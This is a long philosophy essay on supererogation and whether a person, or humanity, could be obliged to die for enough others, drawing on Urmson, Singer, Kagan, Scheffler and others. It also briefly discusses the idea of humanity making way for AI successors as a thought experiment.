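# Whether Anyone Is Obliged to Sacrifice Themselves for Enough Lives, and Whether Humanity Should Give Way to AI

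## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral philosophers have long asked how much a person must give up for strangers and, at the extreme, whether she must give up her life. Suppose a lethal pathogen is about to escape from a laboratory. A technician can stop it only by sealing herself in with it, which would kill her. If she walks out, she will live, but two strangers in the corridor will die. Most people think that staying would be admirable but that walking out would not be wrong.

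The same choice can be posed with more lives at stake. In one version, the pathogen will kill a million people in the city if she walks out. In another, it will kill everyone else alive, more than eight billion people, and end any chance of later generations. In both, staying would mean losing her own life. The number of people above which she has to stay, if there is one, is a threshold. Much of the argument is about whether a threshold exists and what could explain it.

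A newer version puts humanity in the technician's place. Suppose that AI systems could have lives at least as good as human lives, and in far greater numbers, but only if humanity made room for them. Some of the arguments that the technician must stay then seem to apply to the whole species. They lead to artificial replacement, in which humanity ends, by whatever route, so that artificial beings with better lives can exist in its place.

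### Duties, and acts beyond duty

An act is obligatory if not doing it is wrong, forbidden if doing it is wrong, and optional if neither is wrong. Many optional acts have no moral interest. Archer's example in *Heroic Supererogation* is choosing mint ice cream over vanilla.

Moral philosophers long sorted actions into duties, wrongs and matters of indifference. In 1958 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson argued in "Saints and Heroes" that some actions fit none of these categories. In his best-known case, soldiers are practising with live grenades when one slips from someone's hand and rolls towards the squad. One soldier throws himself on it, shielding the others and dying. Nobody would say that he did wrong or that his act was morally indifferent. Urmson thought it was not a duty either, for two reasons that Archer picks out: no one could reasonably demand it of him or blame him for holding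 back. Duty, for Urmson, is the minimum that people need from each other to live together, and they can demand it like a debt.

He illustrated where he drew the line with two doctors. One stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city. He is doing his duty, and he is a hero because most doctors would have been too afraid to stay. The other has no patients there and volunteers to go. He does more than his duty, and his colleagues can't be blamed for staying at home. The danger may be the same for both men, but only the first already had a job to do there. So it matters that the technician in the laboratory is not a guard or a firefighter who signed up for the risk.

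Acts like the soldier's are usually called supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. Archer finds growing agreement that such acts are optional and morally better than the least the agent could permissibly do. *Obligation and Supererogation*, an encyclopedia article on medical ethics, adds that the agent must act voluntarily and for someone else's good. Urmson hardly used the term in 1958, and thirty years later he regretted having brought it into moral philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). He complained that one word now covered both dying for one's comrades and small acts of consideration, but he never took back the claim that the soldier had no duty to die.

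Some philosophers think there are no supererogatory acts. Their main argument, which links "good" to "ought", is that if an act is the best one available, the reasons for it outweigh the reasons for anything else, so it can't be fine not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, and someone who stays at home has broken no rule. "You ought to attend the faculty meeting" can be a demand. If an act is the best one available, everyone has a reason to recommend it, but that doesn't by itself show that a particular person has to do it.

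Pybus, in *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982), attacked the category on different grounds. She argued that anyone who sincerely calls the soldier morally good must think that people, including themselves, ought to be like him. Otherwise they are only admiring him, as they might admire a fine view. She concluded that people ought to be as brave as they humanly can, not that everyone should throw themselves on grenades. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping, she thought, may be just as brave as the soldier. So even if she is right that people have a duty to be brave, her argument doesn't settle whether that duty requires the technician to seal the door.

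Heroes often side with the sceptics. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape the Nazis while working for the Dutch resistance, denied having done anything extraordinary: "I did my duty. That is all". Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay, two philosophers whom Archer discusses, take such people at their word, arguing that heroes probably see moral matters more clearly than onlookers do. But the heroes may be modest, or they may mean that they could not have lived with themselves otherwise, which is a fact about them and not about everyone's duties. The evidence is also lopsided because it comes from people who acted, and we seldom hear from those who judged the risk optional and stayed at home.

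Anyone who accepts that the soldier was free to hold back still has to explain why, and the explanation affects whether the technician could be obliged to stay. Archer describes a Sacrifice View, on which the sacrifice an act requires of the agent can keep it from being a duty. If the soldier could have saved the squad at no risk to himself, he would have had to do it. On this view, the reason to save the squad was strong enough to create a duty and only the sacrifice prevented it, so it makes sense to ask whether a million lives could make a sacrifice obligatory when two could not. Horgan and Timmons think that some moral reasons favour an act without being able to make it a duty. If the reasons for dying to save strangers were all like that, each extra stranger would give the technician one more reason to stay, but no number of them would oblige her.

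Archer thinks the Sacrifice View is best placed to explain heroic acts, though he does not think it is the most plausible general account of supererogation. He also points out that many rescuers felt strong inner satisfaction, so their sacrifice may have been smaller than onlookers assume. Still, he seems right about heroic acts, because the soldier's freedom to step back seems to depend at least partly on the fact that he would die.

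### Four things the question can mean

"Should she stay?" can be about what is best, what she must do, whether anyone could blame her, or what others are allowed to make her do. Two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing if they are answering different questions.

Whether staying is *best* is the easy question. If everyone's life counts equally, staying is best even with only two strangers in the corridor, since one person dies instead of two. With a million, it is best by an enormous margin. The only way to deny this is to doubt that different people's lives can be added up, as some philosophers do.

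Views differ on whether she has a *duty* to stay. Standard consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, impartially considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that this makes the best act always required. On this view, the technician must die to save two strangers, let alone a million. W. D. Ross was not a consequentialist, but he reached nearly the same conclusion. He recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but held that when none of these applies, one must do the most good one can. A more moderate view might let her refuse to die for two strangers but require her to die for three. Many people find that too demanding as well.

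Most people, and many philosophers, believe instead that the duty to do good has a limit. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, say that this limit is hard to locate. They add that a person may have to give up even her life rather than breach a serious constraint, such as the one against killing. Suppose the technician could get out of the laboratory only by killing an innocent colleague who was blocking the exit. Many who think she may leave two strangers behind would say that she may not kill the colleague, even if she dies as a result. So quite ordinary moral views already include a duty to accept death rather than kill. They leave unsettled whether anyone can have a duty to die in order to *help*.

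Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, distinguished what a person ought to do from what others are justified in blaming her for not doing. If a million people are at risk and the technician runs, she may have acted wrongly but have an excuse, because she was terrified and had a few seconds to decide, and few people could be sure of doing better. This weakens one of Urmson's two reasons. He argued that the soldier had no duty because no one could blame him. But if someone can act wrongly without deserving blame, the absence of blame is not enough to show that there was no duty, and Urmson's case depends more on the claim that no one could reasonably demand the act.

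Whether others may *enforce* the sacrifice is a separate question. They may not enforce supererogatory acts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it absurd to force someone to perform one, however much good would come of it. Some duties are not enforceable either. On the reading of the Good Samaritan parable in *Obligation and Supererogation*, the Samaritan had a moral duty to tend the wounded man, though no legal one, and he went beyond even his moral duty when he offered to cover the innkeeper's further costs. The same article says blood donation might also be a moral duty without being a legal one.

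The gap is widest when the sacrifice is a life. A bystander who pushes the technician into the laboratory and locks the door kills one person to save others. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save two, which is a different judgment from thinking that the technician may decline to die for two. Even if a sound argument showed that she must stay, that alone would not make it permissible for the bystander to push her.

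### What can change from case to case

The most obvious variable is how much the agent would lose. The loss can be a ruined coat, a kidney, both legs or a life, and a life can mean sixty more years or one more week. The size of the loss also depends partly on the number saved. If the pathogen were going to kill everyone, the technician would die whichever door she chose, and by staying she would give up only her last few days. Almost anyone would say that she should stay, but that judgment would not be evidence about thresholds. To test for a threshold, the case has to let her survive by leaving, perhaps because she is immune. Even then, she would be alone on the planet, and that life would be worth much less to her than the one she has now. People may think she should stay in the "everyone alive" case partly because she has less to lose, and not only because she would save eight billion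 people.

Cases can vary in how many people the sacrifice would help, from two to everyone, and in how likely it is to succeed. The technician knows that sealing the door will work. Nobody is that certain outside a thought experiment, and a real person who became convinced that her death would save the world would almost certainly be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even in an ordinary rescue, a critic of heroism might say a volunteer ought not to run into a burning house when the chance of saving anyone is slight and the chance of dying is high. Very large numbers make that judgment harder to defend, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves eight thousand lives on average. Whether such an average can create a duty to die is a separate question.

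It may also matter whether the beneficiaries already exist. The strangers in the corridor will lose something if she walks out. But if she leaves and humanity ends, the people who would have been born centuries from now will never exist to lose anything. Some philosophers accept duties to future people but deny that these people have corresponding rights. Others would say that a good life is worth bringing about, whoever gets it.

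Finally, the one making the sacrifice can be a person or a species. The technician can volunteer, but humanity has no single will with which to do so. In practice, some people would be deciding for all the rest, including children and people who had said no. The idea of self-sacrifice is awkward to apply even to a government, which at least has officials and procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how a government could "sacrifice itself" for another state.

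### Existential risk and human extinction

The term *existential risk* soon comes up in arguments about very large numbers. It means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value that the future could hold. People often use it to mean only the risk of extinction. The difference hardly matters for an asteroid strike that would sterilise the planet, because the strike would kill all humans and prevent everything that they or anyone after them might have done.

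An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction and, on some views, human extinction can happen without an existential catastrophe. Humanity could survive for millions of years under a brutal world government that no one could overthrow, and most of what the future could have held would be lost. Or humans could die out and leave behind conscious AI systems that lived well and built a civilisation richer than any human one. Some writers would not call this an existential catastrophe, because they do not regard replacement by flourishing AI as a loss of the future's value. Others would reply that a future without human beings has lost something that no successor could make up for.

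The word "flourishing" is also important. If the successors had no experiences, or had miserable ones, no good lives would replace the human lives that ended, and human extinction would again mean losing the future's value. Lowering existential risk and keeping humanity alive are therefore different aims. Both are reasons to stop an asteroid, but they could require opposite choices if the choice were between humanity and successors who really did live better.

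If the technician can be obliged to die to save enough strangers, it seems that humanity could be obliged to give way for the sake of enough good AI lives. But this may not follow. The technician would be giving up her own life for people who already exist. If humanity gave way, some humans would be giving up other people's lives for beings who need never exist.

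## The case that enough lives make self-sacrifice a duty

Someone who thinks that the technician may leave two strangers to die but must stay for a million is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. A person who can save a stranger's life must do so, even at some cost to herself.
2. The more good she can do, the more she can be required to give up.
3. No cost is exempt. For any cost, including her own death, some amount of good would be enough to require it.
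4. So there is some number of strangers whom she must die to save.

Premises 1 and 2 are not enough, because the sacrifice that duty requires could keep growing with the number of lives saved and never reach a life. Suppose that to save *n* strangers she had to give up a fraction *n*/(*n* + 10) of all the good left in her life. That would be an eleventh for one stranger, half for ten and nine-tenths for ninety. She would have to give up almost everything for a million strangers, but never all of it, however many there were. Premise 3 rules this out, so most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The argument also assumes that many deaths add up to something much worse than one, which some philosophers doubt.

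### The duty to rescue

The best-known argument for premise 1 comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", someone walking past a pond sees a child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out, but doing so will ruin his clothes. Almost everyone agrees that he must. Singer explains this by the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He argued that the same principle obliges people in rich countries to give far more to famine relief than they do.

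Taken literally, the principle seems to require the technician's death, since one life is not comparable in importance to a million. But the pond case is much weaker than the principle it introduces, because people can agree that ruined clothes are no excuse for letting a child drown without agreeing that anyone must die to save others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, to support a duty that strong, Singer would need to start from a case in which someone obviously had to give up both legs for a child, or his life for two children. Neither sacrifice is obviously required, and Singer accepts that the pond case doesn't support such a duty.

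Some of Singer's critics think that even famine relief is too different from saving a child drowning in a pond for the comparison to hold. The child is close by, the rescuer can see whom he would be saving, and nobody else can help. Some conclude that rescue is a separate duty, stronger than the general duty to do good. Suppose a driver is on her way to make a donation that will save two lives, and she passes a drowning child. If she stops, the donation will be too late. If rescue were just one more way of doing good, she would have to drive on, but many people think she must stop.

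This may excuse people from giving to charity, but it doesn't excuse the technician. The emergency is in front of her and only she can end it, so if rescue is an especially strong duty, that duty applies to her.

A long row of ponds, each with a drowning child, is more awkward for the argument. Each rescue would take only a few minutes and get the rescuer's clothes wet, but there is always another child, and saving them all would take up the rest of his life. Many people think he may stop at some point, even if he has saved hundreds of children and could save hundreds more. If they are right, a very large total good doesn't always make a very large total sacrifice a duty. But their judgment may be unreliable, because it is easy to weigh only the next child against the rest of the rescuer's life, instead of weighing hundreds of children against it.

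### Whether duty can cost a life

Ordinary morality supports Premise 2. Archer (2015), in *Saints, Heroes and Moral Necessity*, quotes Sidgwick's summary of the common view that people must help others if it takes no sacrifice, or a sacrifice "very much less in importance than the service rendered". By this standard, a greater service can require a greater sacrifice. The standard doesn't exclude sacrificing one's life, although people who accept it are presumably thinking of smaller sacrifices.

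Some people would stop it there anyway, because they think an act can't be a duty if the agent would have to give up too much. Abal (2019), in *¿Puede existir un deber de sacrificar la propia vida…?* ("Can there be a duty to sacrifice one's own life…?"), offers counterexamples. In one, the members of a squad swear to die for each other if they have to. Someone drops a live grenade near one of them, he runs, and some of his comrades are killed. The survivors can fairly blame him. In another, a tornado hurls an object at a man who can survive only by holding an innocent bystander in front of him. In a third, a sniper is about to shoot a man called Juan, who can save himself only by setting off a bomb that would also kill several families. Abal thinks the men in the last two cases have to accept death, though he admits people will disagree about Juan.

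Juan and the man in the tornado could survive only by killing, like the technician whose colleague blocked the exit, and the soldier was bound by an oath. None of these cases establishes premise 3. The technician's duty to stay would have to come from the good she could do, and perhaps some sacrifices are never required, however many lives they would save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being tortured to death.

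An exemption like this is coherent, but it is hard to combine with sensible views about risk. It would be odd to say that the technician may refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying when a million lives depend on her, and nearly as odd to say it about one in ten. Anyone who exempts certain death therefore has to say how much risk duty can require. If it can require a 99 per cent chance of dying, the last one per cent has to matter more than it plausibly could. If it stops at 30 per cent, the exemption covers much more than certain death and needs a different defence. This counts against the exemption but doesn't refute it, because people live with vague lines all the time.

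### Sterba's bomb and Abal's reply

James Sterba argued for a duty to die in a two-page article in 2013. As Abal reports it, Sterba asked whether a person must foil a plot to blow up a city if doing so would cost her life, and he approached the question through related cases. He held that people must make large economic sacrifices for the poor, keeping only what they need to meet their own basic needs, and that they must risk their lives in a just war. He also held that it can be right to let a runaway trolley kill one person to save five. Finally, he used Philippa Foot's case of people trapped in a flooding cave, where the only way out is to blow up a man stuck in its mouth. They may do it if he would drown with them. If his head is outside and he would live, people disagree, but much depends on how many are trapped. Sterba concluded that there is clearly a duty to die for the city.

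Abal accepts the conclusion but calls the argument invalid. None of the duties Sterba lists requires anyone to die, and Sterba offers no principle that would extend them that far. Soldiers may owe military service in return for the benefits of citizenship, but they face a risk of death, not a certainty. Abal takes Stalingrad to be the bloodiest battle in history, and he calculates that even there only about 13.5 per cent of the Soviet troops in the counter-offensive died or went missing. The trolley and cave cases are about killing somebody else. A person could consistently think it right to turn the trolley towards a stranger and deny that she would have to throw herself in front of it. That position is not very attractive, though, because she would be imposing on the stranger a loss she would not bear herself for the same five people.

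Abal then gives two arguments of his own. The first uses a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the man stuck in the cave mouth is going to drown anyway, blowing him up saves the others and leaves him no worse off, so he would have to agree if asked. This argument seems right, but it applies only to people who are about to die whatever they do. Abal concedes that such cases are unusual and that Sterba's bomb is not one of them.

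His other argument is meant to cover people who could have lived. It ranks moral considerations by which one wins when they conflict. Write ">" for "matters more than":

1. Not using an innocent person as a shield > saving one's own life.
2. For some number *n*, not killing *n* innocent people as a side effect > not using one person as a shield.
3. For some larger number *n* + *x*, saving *n* + *x* people > not killing *n* people as a side effect.
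4. So saving *n* + *x* people > not using one person as a shield.
5. So saving *n* + *x* people > saving one's own life.

Abal defends step 2 by pointing out that, if it were false, people would have to kill any number of bystanders as a side effect rather than use one as a shield. Step 3 extends the common judgment that a trolley should be turned away from five people even if it will then kill one. The rest follows if "matters more than" is transitive, as "taller than" is. A person must then die to save any group large enough to justify using an innocent person as a shield. Abal doesn't say how large that group is, and people who think no number could justify using someone as a shield will reject step 2.

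Even if we grant all the premises, the transitivity is doubtful, as Abal's own example of the soldier shows. Suppose the soldier has sworn to die for a comrade. Keeping the oath matters more than saving his own life. Now suppose he could abandon the comrade and pull ten strangers out of a river without risk to himself. Saving ten people plausibly matters more than keeping the oath. By Abal's reasoning, the soldier would have to die for the ten strangers if that were the only way to save them. But he could accept both judgments and deny this, because he never swore to die for the strangers.

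The shield case has the same structure. A man may not use a bystander to save himself, because the bystander has a right not to be used that way. It doesn't follow that the man's life always ranks below anything that could outweigh that right. Abal's argument would work if all moral considerations could be placed on one scale, but someone who thinks the technician is free to leave has no reason to grant that they can.

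### Rescuers who said they had no choice

Some rescuers, like Weidner, said they had only done their duty. Others, some of them decades later, said they could not have done anything else. Raoul Wallenberg, a Swedish businessman, went to Budapest in 1944 to protect Jews from deportation. He issued Swedish passports and climbed onto deportation trains to pass papers to the people inside. When a friend asked him to take more care of himself, he replied that it was frightening at times, "but I have no choice". Estimates of how many people he helped save run as high as a hundred thousand. The Soviet army arrested him in January 1945, and Soviet authorities later said he had died in captivity.

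Archer takes these statements literally, but not as reports of a duty. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what a person ought to do and what she finds she must do because, given her character, she cannot do otherwise. A duty to keep a promise still existed if she breaks it, but if she says "I could never walk away" and then walks away, she was wrong about herself. In 1521 Martin Luther refused to renounce his writings, saying that he could do no other. We can believe him without thinking that everyone in his place had a duty to refuse. Wallenberg may likewise have been unable to go home knowing that he could do more, but this doesn't show that another Swede would have done wrong by staying in Stockholm.

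Archer also argues that an act is a sacrifice only if the agent could have done something better for herself. If Wallenberg was incapable of leaving, he had no such option and so made no sacrifice. On the Sacrifice View, he would therefore have been obliged to act as he did, while a man who cared less would not have been. Archer finds it unacceptable to hold people to stricter standards because they care more, so he rejects the view as a general account of what limits duty.

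Archer makes the point with less dramatic cases in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* (2016). A Londoner known as the Free Help Guy offers strangers free help and says that he gets more out of it than they do. Archer imagines a counterpart, No Help Nigel, who finds helping duller than daytime television. If duty were limited only by how much of a burden helping is, the Free Help Guy would have to spend his free afternoons helping and Nigel would not. Andrew Flescher, whom Archer quotes, defends a similar result and says that heroes have an "expanded, and continually expanding, sense of duty". Even if Flescher is right, his view gives heroes a duty to be heroic but doesn't change what a frightened laboratory technician is obliged to do.

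It is also hard to believe that Wallenberg made no sacrifice. Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, more plausibly measures a sacrifice by the loss of things that are good for people, whether or not the person feels the loss or gains something else from it. By this measure, a man who gives up his life makes a sacrifice even if he could not have lived with himself otherwise.

Carbonell's main claim is that people who do far more than duty requires increase everyone else's duties. Her examples include Susan Tom, a single mother in California who adopted more than a dozen children, all ill or disabled, and Paul Farmer, a doctor who lived for a time in a hut beside the clinic he had founded in Haiti. Carbonell argues that nobody can have a duty to make a sacrifice that she could reasonably believe is too great. Before hearing of Tom, a person might reasonably think that such a life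 would be unbearable for anyone. Afterwards she knows that someone can live it with good humour. If she gives $100 a year to charity, she now has less reason to think that giving much more would be unbearable, so she may have a duty to give more.

The obvious objection is that ignorance excuses people from blame without removing their duties. Carbonell replies with the example of parents in 1650 who smoked around their children. No one could have known about the harm, and she thinks it strange to say that they had a duty to stop. She adds that even if she is wrong, the range of things people can be blamed for would still grow.

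None of this makes dying a duty. Carbonell allows that what Tom and Farmer do may remain beyond duty while smaller sacrifices become required, and she sets aside people who perform a single heroic act. Her argument depends on showing that a burden can fit into a full life, which no one can show about dying. The technician is not overestimating how much she would lose by dying. The argument has more bearing on risk, since people who hid refugees for years and lived to describe it may show that danger is easier to live with than most people suppose. Duty could then require people to take greater risks.

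### Kagan's challenge

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan put the burden of proof on those who think the technician may leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that every moral view gives people some reason to promote the good of all. Anyone who thinks people may sometimes do less than the best must therefore justify this, and Kagan argued that no justification yet proposed succeeds. If he is right, the technician must die to save even two strangers, so the argument about a million is unnecessary.

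Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing justification. Fiona Woollard argues that people's bodies would not really belong to them if they had to give them up whenever others would gain slightly more. Frances Kamm argues that people who always had to do what was best would matter only as means to good results. Kagan suspects that such proposals restate the permission in grander language. That seems too harsh on Woollard, who says what would be lost without the permission. But her argument is about having to give way for *slightly* greater benefits. The technician's body can still be her own even if she would have to give it up to save a city, just as a house can belong to its owner even if firefighters may pull it down to stop a fire from spreading. Kamm's argument is also limited, since it only opposes always having to do what is best. So even if these replies succeed against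 Kagan, they do not refute premise 3.

Kagan's position depends on the assumption that a permission to do less than the best needs a justification. Many people are more confident that no one has to die to save two strangers than they are in any theory they could offer to defend that judgment, and they would give up the theory first. They can't be nearly as confident that no one has to die to save a million.

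Some consequentialists argue that their view is less demanding than it looks, because people know their own and their families' needs better than those of strangers and so do the most good close to home. This may be true of everyday choices, but it doesn't make the view less demanding for the technician, who needs no special knowledge to see that two deaths are worse than one.

### Weaker duties to help

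Another way to resist the argument is to weaken the duty to do good until it no longer requires her death. Some libertarian views go furthest, holding that people have duties not to harm each other but no duty to help, which would make premise 1 false. But these views also permit the man at the pond to watch the child drown, even if he could save the child without giving up anything.

Less drastic versions keep some duty to help but do little to protect the technician. One is satisficing, the view that people need only do enough good, such as half or two-thirds of the most they could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who could save six people but would die doing so. He may be allowed to save only three or four, but he would still die. The technician has no smaller rescue to choose. If she walks out, she saves nobody else, which is not enough however "enough" is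 defined. Satisficing also gives the wrong answer when helping requires no sacrifice, since it lets someone who has already done enough good refuse to push a button that would do more.

Kant's idea of an imperfect duty allows people some freedom about when and how much to help, provided that they make other people's good one of their aims. A technician who had given years to a hospital might say that she had done her part. But some defenders of the idea say that a person who won't help even when she would lose almost nothing by it hasn't really adopted that aim. If they are right, she is excused in other cases mainly because of how much she would lose by helping, rather than because she is free to choose when to help.

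Liam Murphy proposes that nobody has to do more than her fair share, meaning what she would have to do if everyone else were doing theirs. He argues that other people's failures shouldn't make her duty heavier. This sharply reduces what a donor owes to famine relief. The proposal doesn't apply when only one person can help, because there is no one to share the burden with. It also has an ugly result in small cases. If two people could save a third for $10 each and one refuses, Murphy's view implies that the other has no duty to pay the full $20.

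Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism is the most promising of these theories, because it does take account of the burdens that rules place on the people who live by them. On his view, an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority, say 90 per cent, accepted them. Getting people to accept a rule requiring them to die for two strangers would take enormous effort, and many would break it anyway. The best rules may therefore let the technician leave the two strangers to die.

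The result would be different for a separate rule that required people to give up their lives when that was the only way to save a city. Hardly anyone would ever have to follow it, so it would burden people very little. Even if people followed it only three times in ten, it would save 300,000 lives on average each time a million were at stake. The main danger is that people who had absorbed the rule would die for emergencies they had misjudged or imagined, so it would need strict conditions about evidence. The technician would meet them, because she knows what the sealed door will do. Rule-consequentialism therefore gives her some protection from a duty to die when few lives are at stake, and quite possibly none when a million are.

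Most people who think she may leave the two strangers would explain it more simply, by saying that staying would kill her. That fact plays no role in satisficing or fair shares, and it matters in Hooker's theory only through the effects of everyone accepting a rule. Under a personal permission, the harm to her counts directly in deciding whether she may leave.

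## How the permission to save oneself is weighed against numbers

If the harm to the technician counts directly, the next question is how much it counts. The best-known answer is in Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982). He proposed letting each person give her own interests M times as much weight as anyone else's, where M is the multiplier. She may then do what she prefers unless some alternative would be better overall and other people would lose more than M times as much from her choice as she would lose from the alternative.

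The rule becomes simple when everyone stands to lose an equally good life. N strangers will die if the technician leaves, and she will die if she stays, so she must stay if N is greater than M and may leave otherwise.

If M is 10, she may let ten strangers die to save herself, but she must die to save eleven. If M is 1,000,000, she may let a million people die, but she must die to save 1,000,001. Every finite multiplier yields a threshold, because some number of lives is always larger.

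The threshold could still be higher than the number of people who could be saved. If M were ten billion, she would be permitted to let everyone now alive die. But the same M also applies to small losses, where it gives strange results. Suppose that she and a stranger each have forty good years left, and that we measure each person's loss as an amount of time.

| Multiplier (M) | Strangers she must die for | Most she must give up to save one stranger |
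|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 or more | Just under 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1,001 or more | Just under 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 or more | About 21 minutes |
| 10,000,000,000 | More than ten billion | About an eighth of a second |

If M is 10, she might have to spend more than three years in prison to save one stranger, which is very demanding in ordinary life. She could watch someone drown to avoid being half an hour late if M is 1,000,000. The philosopher Helen Frowe, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, is among those who worry that no single weight gives acceptable results in every case.

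Scheffler called the formula's mathematical precision "wholly artificial", though he thought common-sense morality relies on rough weightings of this kind. He also left open whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require.

### A multiplier that rises with the loss

A case in Wessels's *Beyond the Call of Duty* (2015) shows why it is hard to keep M constant. A donor can save one life by giving €50 or a hundred lives by giving €5,000. Wessels supposes that he must give at least €50 but that giving €5,000 goes beyond his duty, and she invites readers who disagree to change the sums. Each life costs €50 either way, so if every euro is an equal loss to the donor, a constant M can't produce both verdicts.

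The obvious fix is to let M rise with the size of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a multiplier of about five when the loss is a headache and twenty or thirty when it is both legs or a life. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) also proposes replacing Scheffler's fixed proportion. A rising multiplier can require someone to give up an afternoon for a stranger without requiring her to die for twenty strangers. But there is still a threshold. If M is thirty for the loss of a life, the technician must die for thirty-one people.

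In Wessels's example, the donor could also save 101 lives by giving €10,000, or 200 by giving €10,050. She argues that giving exactly €10,000 would be wrong, even though it saves more people than duty demands, because he could have saved 99 more for another €50, which would make little difference to him. The same reasoning applies to the technician. Suppose she has decided to stay and could also save a second group by closing a valve on her way to the door. Although she was free to save no one, she has no excuse for leaving the valve open once she is giving up her life anyway.

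### The permission and killing

A more serious defect of Scheffler's formula is that it compares the sizes of the losses but ignores who causes them. If M is 10, the formula permits the technician to leave ten people to die, but it apparently also permits her to kill ten people who are blocking the exit.

Kagan made this objection with an example that Scheffler quotes. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough that they need not pay, it is also large enough that a man may kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

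Scheffler replied that the two choices differ in how much the agent gives up. A man who kills for money usually also gets horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so he gives up much less by not killing than by parting with $10,000 of his own. Scheffler conceded that a killer with no qualms was a harder case for his view, but replied that such a man might still be wrong about his own good, and that killings usually do more harm to other people than the example suggests.

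This reply gives the technician's colleagues little protection. She would be killing to save her own life, and most people would rather live with terrible guilt than die. The permission therefore seems to need a separate constraint against killing, which ordinary morality already has. But anyone who adds this constraint has to explain why a threat to one's own life can outweigh the duty to save others but not the duty not to harm them. Philosophers disagree about whether it can ever outweigh the duty not to harm. Many think, for example, that a person may vaporise an innocent man who has been thrown off a cliff and is about to crush her. Fewer think she may throw a bystander in front of a trolley to save herself.

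### Reasons that require and reasons that only permit

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of weight the technician's life has. A *requiring* reason tends to make an act a duty. If a child is drowning, a passer-by has a requiring reason to pull her out, and he must do it unless something outweighs that reason. A *justifying* reason can make an act permissible but doesn't tend to make it a duty. If the passer-by would lose both legs in the rescue, that may justify him in standing back, but it doesn't make the rescue wrong.

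Suppose that the technician's reason to save herself is a requiring reason, exactly ten times as strong as her reason to save one stranger. She must then stay if there are eleven strangers in the corridor, but she must leave if there are nine, because her reason to save herself is stronger. She may choose only if there are exactly ten. This is Kagan's objection to weighing requiring reasons against each other, and it is a good one, because such weighing implies that a soldier who threw himself on a grenade would act wrongly if he saved nine comrades and would merely do his duty if he saved eleven.

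Derek Parfit answered that the two reasons have no precise relative weights. There might be a wide range, say from three strangers to a thousand, in which neither reason is stronger and they aren't exactly equal either. Within that range, she may do as she likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether her freedom depends on such an obscure claim, and whether she would lose it if the moral truth were precise.

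The range also has a lower end. Maximilian Kolbe, a prisoner in Auschwitz, gave his life for one other prisoner. If a person's reason to save himself is clearly stronger than his reason to save one stranger, Parfit's view implies that Kolbe should have let the other man die, which hardly anyone believes.

Douglas Portmore separates what is moral from what is rational. In an early version of his view, people are always morally permitted to do either what their moral reasons favour or what all their reasons together favour. So heroism is never immoral, but it may go against the balance of reasons. To count more heroism as rational, Portmore later argued that reasons apply first to long sequences of acts and that a reasonable life balances altruism with self-interest. Someone can volunteer at a food bank today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round. Both plans are reasonable, so it is reasonable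 either to volunteer or to relax today.

This works for food banks, but a technician who dies for two strangers loses so much that no plan containing her death is reasonably balanced. Portmore accepts that her sacrifice would be irrational, though morally permitted. This is easier to believe than the claim that her sacrifice would be wrong, but it is still odd to say that the soldier with the grenade acts irrationally.

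Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert have a simpler solution, in which the technician has a permission that carries its own weight but never counts toward a duty to save herself. If it outweighs the duty to save ten strangers, it also outweighs the duty to save any smaller number. In all those cases she may leave, but she may also stay, because the permission doesn't forbid it. Even if the limit is exactly ten, she has a choice in every case below it.

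The main objection to this view is that people also seem to have a distinctively personal reason to look after themselves. Someone who ruins her own health for nothing has been foolish, and it seems wrong to say only that she failed in an impartial duty to promote everyone's good. But this isn't a strong objection, since Hurka and Shubert's permission could be combined with a reason of prudence that doesn't affect moral duty.

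Their view can also include a second permission, to give one's own good *less* weight than other people's. A young technician may want to die in place of an old man, although she would lose sixty years of life and he would gain ten. The outcome would be worse from an impartial standpoint, but many people would not call her choice wrong. Scheffler's appeal to people's special concern for themselves does not explain that judgment.

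Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) builds on the same distinction between kinds of reason. According to a review of the book, Pummer thinks that autonomy, as well as costs, can permit people not to help. He uses the framework to defend effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with the resources one gives. He tries to do this without relying on controversial moral theories, but Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that he can.

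Hurka and Shubert seem to describe the technician's freedom best, but on their view it is still limited. The duty to save lives gets stronger with each life and will eventually outweigh a permission of fixed weight. Parfit's range also has an upper end, though a blurred one.

### Views with no threshold

Someone who thinks no number of lives could oblige the technician to stay has to change the weights in one of three ways: by making the permission unlimited for the gravest losses, by letting the multiplier rise without bound as the loss grows, or by capping the weight of the lives saved.

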